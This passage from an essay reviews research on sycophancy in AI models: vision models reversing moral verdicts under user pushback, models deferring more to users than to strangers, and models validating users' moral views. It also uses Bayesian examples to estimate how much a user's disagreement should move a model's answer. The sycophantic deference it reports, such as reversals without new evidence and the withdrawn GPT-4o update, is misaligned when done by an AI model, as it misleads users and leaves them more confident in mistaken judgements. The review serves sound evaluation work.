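Users in the forum studies tell their side of a story but don't argue with the verdict. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when users do argue. The researchers showed 13 models that can interpret images 1,264 real-world pictures and 600 artificial ones, and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. Whatever the model answered, the user then disagreed and pressed it to reconsider, without offering new evidence.

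GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 2.5% of the real-world pictures and 8.7% of the artificial ones, while InternVL3.5-38B reversed its verdict on 66% and 61%. On average, the eight open-source models reversed 34% of their verdicts on real-world pictures and 43% on artificial ones. The five proprietary models reversed 7% and 16%.

Most of the open-source models switched from "not morally wrong" to "morally wrong" more often than the reverse. Some of them had stopped distinguishing between pictures, so this asymmetry doesn't necessarily mean that their moral approval is fragile. After the objection, Qwen2-VL-2B called practically every picture morally wrong, including those it had already labelled wrong. A model that gives the same answer for every picture isn't following the user's opinion, even if the two often agree.

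Rabby and colleagues could also check whether the reversals helped, because both sets of pictures come with moral labels. Accuracy fell on the real-world pictures but rose for several models on the artificial ones. People wrote the labels, so higher accuracy may only mean closer agreement with those people's judgements. But if the labels are roughly right, some of these reversals were corrections. Most models remained below 50% accuracy on the artificial pictures, and someone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong more than half the time has good reason to change her answer when challenged.

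The experiment counts only complete reversals, so a model that became much less confident but kept its verdict would look the same as one that did not respond to the objection. Conciliationists would often recommend this drop in confidence, and Wang and Koch's method can detect it.

These rates describe particular models and may not apply to the ones people use now. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, both by Wang and Koch. None of the five studies tested GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer.

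Rabby and colleagues could make models reverse their verdicts much less often by having them reason step by step from what was visible in the picture. In one case, this reduced reversals on the real-world pictures from 27% to under 1%. That is an improvement in their experiment, because the user objected whether the model was right or wrong, so an objection was no evidence of a mistake. But real users object more often when something is wrong. A model that almost never changes its verdict could do very well on this test and still ignore a user who noticed a real mistake.

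## Telling warranted revision from giving in

A model that changes its moral verdict when a user objects may be giving in or responding properly to evidence. To tell which, you need to compare how far it moved with how far it should have moved.

### How far an answer should move

Suppose a user tells a model about a man who read his teenage daughter's diary because he was worried about her. The model gives a probability of 0.8 that this was wrong, which we can treat as its credence. The user says it was fine and gives no reason. Users like this one are right about such questions 60% of the time.

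Under the odds rule used earlier, the model should divide its odds of 4 to 1 by the user's odds of 1.5 to 1. The result is odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a credence of about 0.73.

A model that drops to 0.3 has revised far too much, since a drop that large would be correct only if the user were right roughly 90% of the time. If it stays at 0.8, it has revised slightly too little.

Even a changed verdict can be warranted. If the model had started with a credence of 0.55 that the man did something wrong, the same user's opinion should have lowered it to 0.45, and the model should now say that he probably did nothing wrong. A researcher who measures sycophancy by counting changed answers would include this one.

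If the user only repeats the opinion, the model's confidence should stay at 0.73. If the model treated each repetition as a new judgement, its confidence would fall to 0.54 the third time the user said it and 0.44 the fourth. Each step would look reasonable, but the model would have given in to persistence.

### When users judge their own conduct

The 60% is the hardest number to justify, because moral reliability is hard to check even in a friend, and a model usually knows very little about the user.

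The case is harder if the user is the father who read the diary. Suppose half the acts people ask about were wrong, and people call their own conduct fine 95% of the time when it was fine and 75% of the time when it was wrong. They are still right 60% of the time overall, but an admission of wrongdoing is stronger evidence than a denial. If the father says he did nothing wrong, the model should lower its confidence that he did wrong from 0.8 to only about 0.76. If he says he was wrong, the model should raise it to about 0.95, compared with 0.86 if a disinterested user who is right equally often said the same.

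These figures are invented, but people have a motive to excuse themselves, so an admission should usually count for more than a defence. The father also chose which facts to mention, so the model's original 0.8 may already be too favourable to him. But he knows his daughter and the model doesn't. If he insists that reading the diary was fine, he may be relying on something he left out, and the model could ask him about it.

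### Comparing the user with a stranger

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares the user with a stranger, so it doesn't have to estimate the user's reliability. It asks a model how probable a claim is under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains some evidence but nobody's opinion. In the second, it adds that a named person believes the claim. In the third, the user says "I believe" it. The model knows equally little about the named person and the user, so it should give their opinions roughly equal weight. Any extra movement towards the user looks like deference.

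All six models in the main results moved further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a stranger's. With a stranger's opinion, GPT-4o-mini still showed about four-fifths of the shift it showed with the user's, while Llama 3.2 1B showed almost none of its shift. If the reported figures use natural logarithms, the extra effect of the opinion being the user's would raise a probability of 0.80 to about 0.81 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to about 0.93 for Llama 3.2 1B.

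Atwell and colleagues also measure whether the user's opinion makes a model's answers less coherent. The model estimates the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to calculate from these estimates what probability the model should give the claim after seeing the evidence. The error is the difference between that probability and the one the model actually gives.

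Suppose the benchmark is 0.6. One model has over-revised in response to the evidence and gives 0.7. When the user agrees with the claim, the model moves to 0.8, which doubles its error. Another model has under-revised and gives 0.5. The same user's agreement moves it to 0.6, which removes its error, but only by accident, since the model moved to agree with the user and not because it had reconsidered the evidence.

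In the experiments, the user's opinion increased the error in the first kind of case for all six models, significantly for four of them, and reduced it in the second kind for all six. The error had to increase in the first kind because the researchers included only cases where the user pushed the model further past the benchmark, so the experiments mainly show how large the effects are. With all cases combined, the error rose significantly for the two Llama models and didn't change significantly for the other four.

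A conciliationist should object to the benchmark because it is based on the evidence but not on the user's opinion. If a model correctly arrives at 0.8 and then moves to 0.73, as the user's opinion warrants, the error measure counts the move as a new error of 0.07. This is inconsistent with Atwell and colleagues' own view that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, although the comparison with a stranger is consistent with it.

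The method is also harder to apply to morality than to forecasting. If the daughter had talked about running away, that might be part of what made it acceptable to read her diary, so it is odd to ask how likely she was to talk about running away if reading the diary was acceptable. Only one of the study's three tasks was about morality, and the main figures combine all three. The other two tasks were predicting how conversations would end and what people in a given country would find acceptable.

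Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers. Before this training, the model moved further towards a user's opinion than towards a stranger's. In one version of the test, the training reduced that gap by about 90%, partly because the model moved much further towards the stranger's opinion than before. The total shift fell by only a third.

### Asking what the opposite opinion would have done

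*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares a model's answers when the user expresses opposite opinions. Its moral test uses 500 posts from the forum r/AmItheAsshole, with an added line such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole" or "I'm certain OP is not the asshole", where OP is the person who wrote the post. Because the user is judging somebody else, the test avoids the problem of self-interest.

The score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. If a model blames 80% of posters when the user blames them and 40% when the user clears them, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.3. If the user's opinion makes no difference, the score is 0. On the forum posts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, a ratio of more than 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least responsive of the six models, averaged 0.13. Scores were much higher on a non-moral task, choosing the better of two answers to a question.

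Bhalla and Gligorić argue that the added line contains no new facts or arguments, so a model that changes its answer must be responding to social pressure. Conciliationists would disagree, because an opinion can itself be evidence. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and a model judges 100 posts. The model's credence that the poster was at fault is above 0.6 for 40 posts, below 0.4 for another 40, and in between for the remaining 20. If it revised correctly, it would follow the user on only those 20. It would then blame 60 posters if the user blamed them all and 40 if the user cleared them all, which gives a score of 0.18, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's average.

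A small positive score is therefore not a fault in itself. Mistral's score is much harder to excuse, since only a very reliable user or a great many close cases would justify it. Scores also tended to rise as users sounded more certain. That might be reasonable if confident people were right more often, but the studies of extremists suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic was an unreliable remedy on a set of debate questions. The instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more inclined to disagree with the user.

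Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that took the model through five steps. The model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, says what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then gives a final answer. This brought most models' scores close to zero. The examples were about debate questions, but they also reduced most models' scores on the forum posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, going further against users on the debate questions.

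This procedure resembles the self-checking that Nguyen recommends, but its comparison is meant to detect the user's influence rather than the model's own mistakes. A conciliationist might have the model also check whether the user's opinion is any reason to doubt the answer it reached alone. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that the model could still respond to explicit evidence, but only with Claude Sonnet and only on debate questions.

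### Can developers remove sycophancy alone?

In-context updating means changing an answer because of information in the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model that defers to a user's false claim is doing the same thing as one that accepts a good correction, except that it gives the claim too much weight. The paper's experiments use factual multiple-choice questions.

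In one study, researchers added a claim supporting a wrong answer to questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly. The models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

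But models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. To see whether the models were seeking approval, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, so on these questions, the models' agreement with the user doesn't seem to depend on whether the user will see the answer.

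Models that resist users also tend to resist good sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. When models were told to resist the user, those that became less willing to follow users also became less willing to follow good sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

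Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found 1,000 of each model's billions of weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to accept correct answers from credible sources. The researchers then searched separately for the weights that supported updating from such sources, and about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave a 70% to 85% overlap, so the two mechanisms are related but not identical.

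This matters for anyone who wants to train sycophancy away, because rewarding a model whenever it keeps its answer may produce a model that ignores corrections. You would need to train and test it on cases where it should change its mind as well as cases where it shouldn't. Shapira and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so their results leave open whether training can separate sycophancy from warranted revision. They think this will probably require targeted training.

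It is unclear how far this applies to moral questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models validate users' moral views too readily. Removing deference about chemistry might therefore leave a model just as willing to tell someone that they treated their sister fairly. The trade-off they found may also be weaker in ethics, or absent.

### Engaging with a view without adopting it

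A good adviser can tell a father that she understands why he was frightened for his daughter and still say that he shouldn't have read her diary. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view even if you still disagree with it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows that some tests wrongly count it as sycophancy.

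Isley and colleagues studied replies to people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so these results are about moral advice. More receptive replies also tended to show four common signs of sycophancy, including validation and indirectness. They then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdicts. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 98% of cases but scored as much more sycophantic.

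Two hundred participants rated receptive rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person who asked would be more likely to listen to them. The difference was slightly larger among participants who thought that person was in the wrong, so they weren't just rewarding replies that excused someone they sympathised with. Rewriting replies that models had written improved ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already quite receptive. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their behaviour.

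Isley and colleagues measured deference separately from tone by comparing a model's verdicts on the user's own account and on a neutral third-person version, much as Li and colleagues did. They didn't treat the forum's verdict as the correct answer. This seems wise, because even when the forum's top comment and a model both blamed the person who asked, participants judged that person not at fault 27% of the time.

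A score of 0.5 on their measure means that the model is as likely to be harsher as it is to be more lenient when the user is the person involved. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Li and colleagues reported results that look much worse, but they tested older models and counted tactful omissions as clearing the user. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the new measure, so a model could score 0.5 while changing many of its verdicts.

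The ideal score may not be 0.5, either. If you learn that the person telling a story is excusing their own behavior, you have some reason to trust the story less. A reasonable judge might then be slightly harsher towards the user than towards a stranger in a neutral account.

Isley and colleagues also found a way to make a model more receptive without making it much more deferential. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its reply first and then revised the wording while keeping the judgement, it became much more receptive and its deference score rose only to 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern.

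### Why an echo is no evidence

You also have to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's agreement. Suppose you are 70% sure that you treated your sister fairly, and a chatbot says you did. If it says this to 90% of people who were fair and 90% of people who weren't, you have learned nothing and should stay at 70%. If it says this to 90% of people who were fair but only 30% of people who weren't, you should go up to about 88%.

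Most chatbots are probably somewhere in between. If one clears 95% of people who were fair and 80% of people who weren't, its agreement should raise your confidence that you were fair only from 0.7 to about 0.73. Its criticism deserves more attention because it seldom criticises anyone, so if it says you were unfair, your confidence should drop to about 0.37.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) extends the point to chatbots that give you examples supporting your view. In their model, you choose a hypothesis h\* with probability p(h\*), your confidence that it is true. The chatbot then gives you an example d with probability p(d | h\*), as if h\* were true. Averaged over the hypotheses you might have chosen, the chance of seeing d is the sum of p(d | h\*)p(h\*), which is how likely you thought d was before you asked. The example therefore reflects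 only your existing beliefs. On average, it doesn't change your confidence in any hypothesis, so you get no closer to the truth.

You have only one conversation, with one hypothesis in mind. If the chatbot keeps giving you examples that fit your hypothesis and you mistake them for a fair sample, you will become more and more confident. This can happen even if you follow Bayes' rule perfectly and have no wish to hear that you are right.

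Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two will find 8-10-12 reassuring, although it fits both rules. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5 points out of 100. Among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points. However, people who saw examples chosen to contradict their guess weren't significantly more likely to find the rule than people who saw examples chosen to support it.

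The experiment was about number patterns, so it doesn't show how people respond to moral advice. But the same argument applies if you ask a chatbot whether you were fair to your sister and it lists only the considerations in your favour. Each may be true and a good reason. You could assess them for yourself, as Hills recommends, and still be misled because you never heard the considerations against you.

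### What developers ask of their models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update. As *SpecEval* (2025) notes, OpenAI's rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, so a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

Those rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Fortune quotes it as saying that the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter or always agree with them. The Decoder quotes its aim that models act like "a firm sounding board". According to *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a set of research notes, the February 2025 version says that a model may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle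 false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, apart from some specialised ones. *Enterprise Sycophancy* quotes Anthropic's guidance that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. That would rule out becoming evasive because a user is angry, but it shouldn't stop the model from saying "I'm not sure" when a user's disagreement really has brought its confidence close to 0.5.

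Under these norms, a model shouldn't change its answer just to please someone, but the norms don't settle how much weight a user's disagreement deserves. The same gap appears when developers measure sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. The automatic classifier's criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether it maintained its position when challenged. A model could do well on both by never changing its position. To determine whether Claude was right to maintain its position, the classifier would also have to assess the user's challenge, which in an argument about a relationship often means deciding who was in the wrong.
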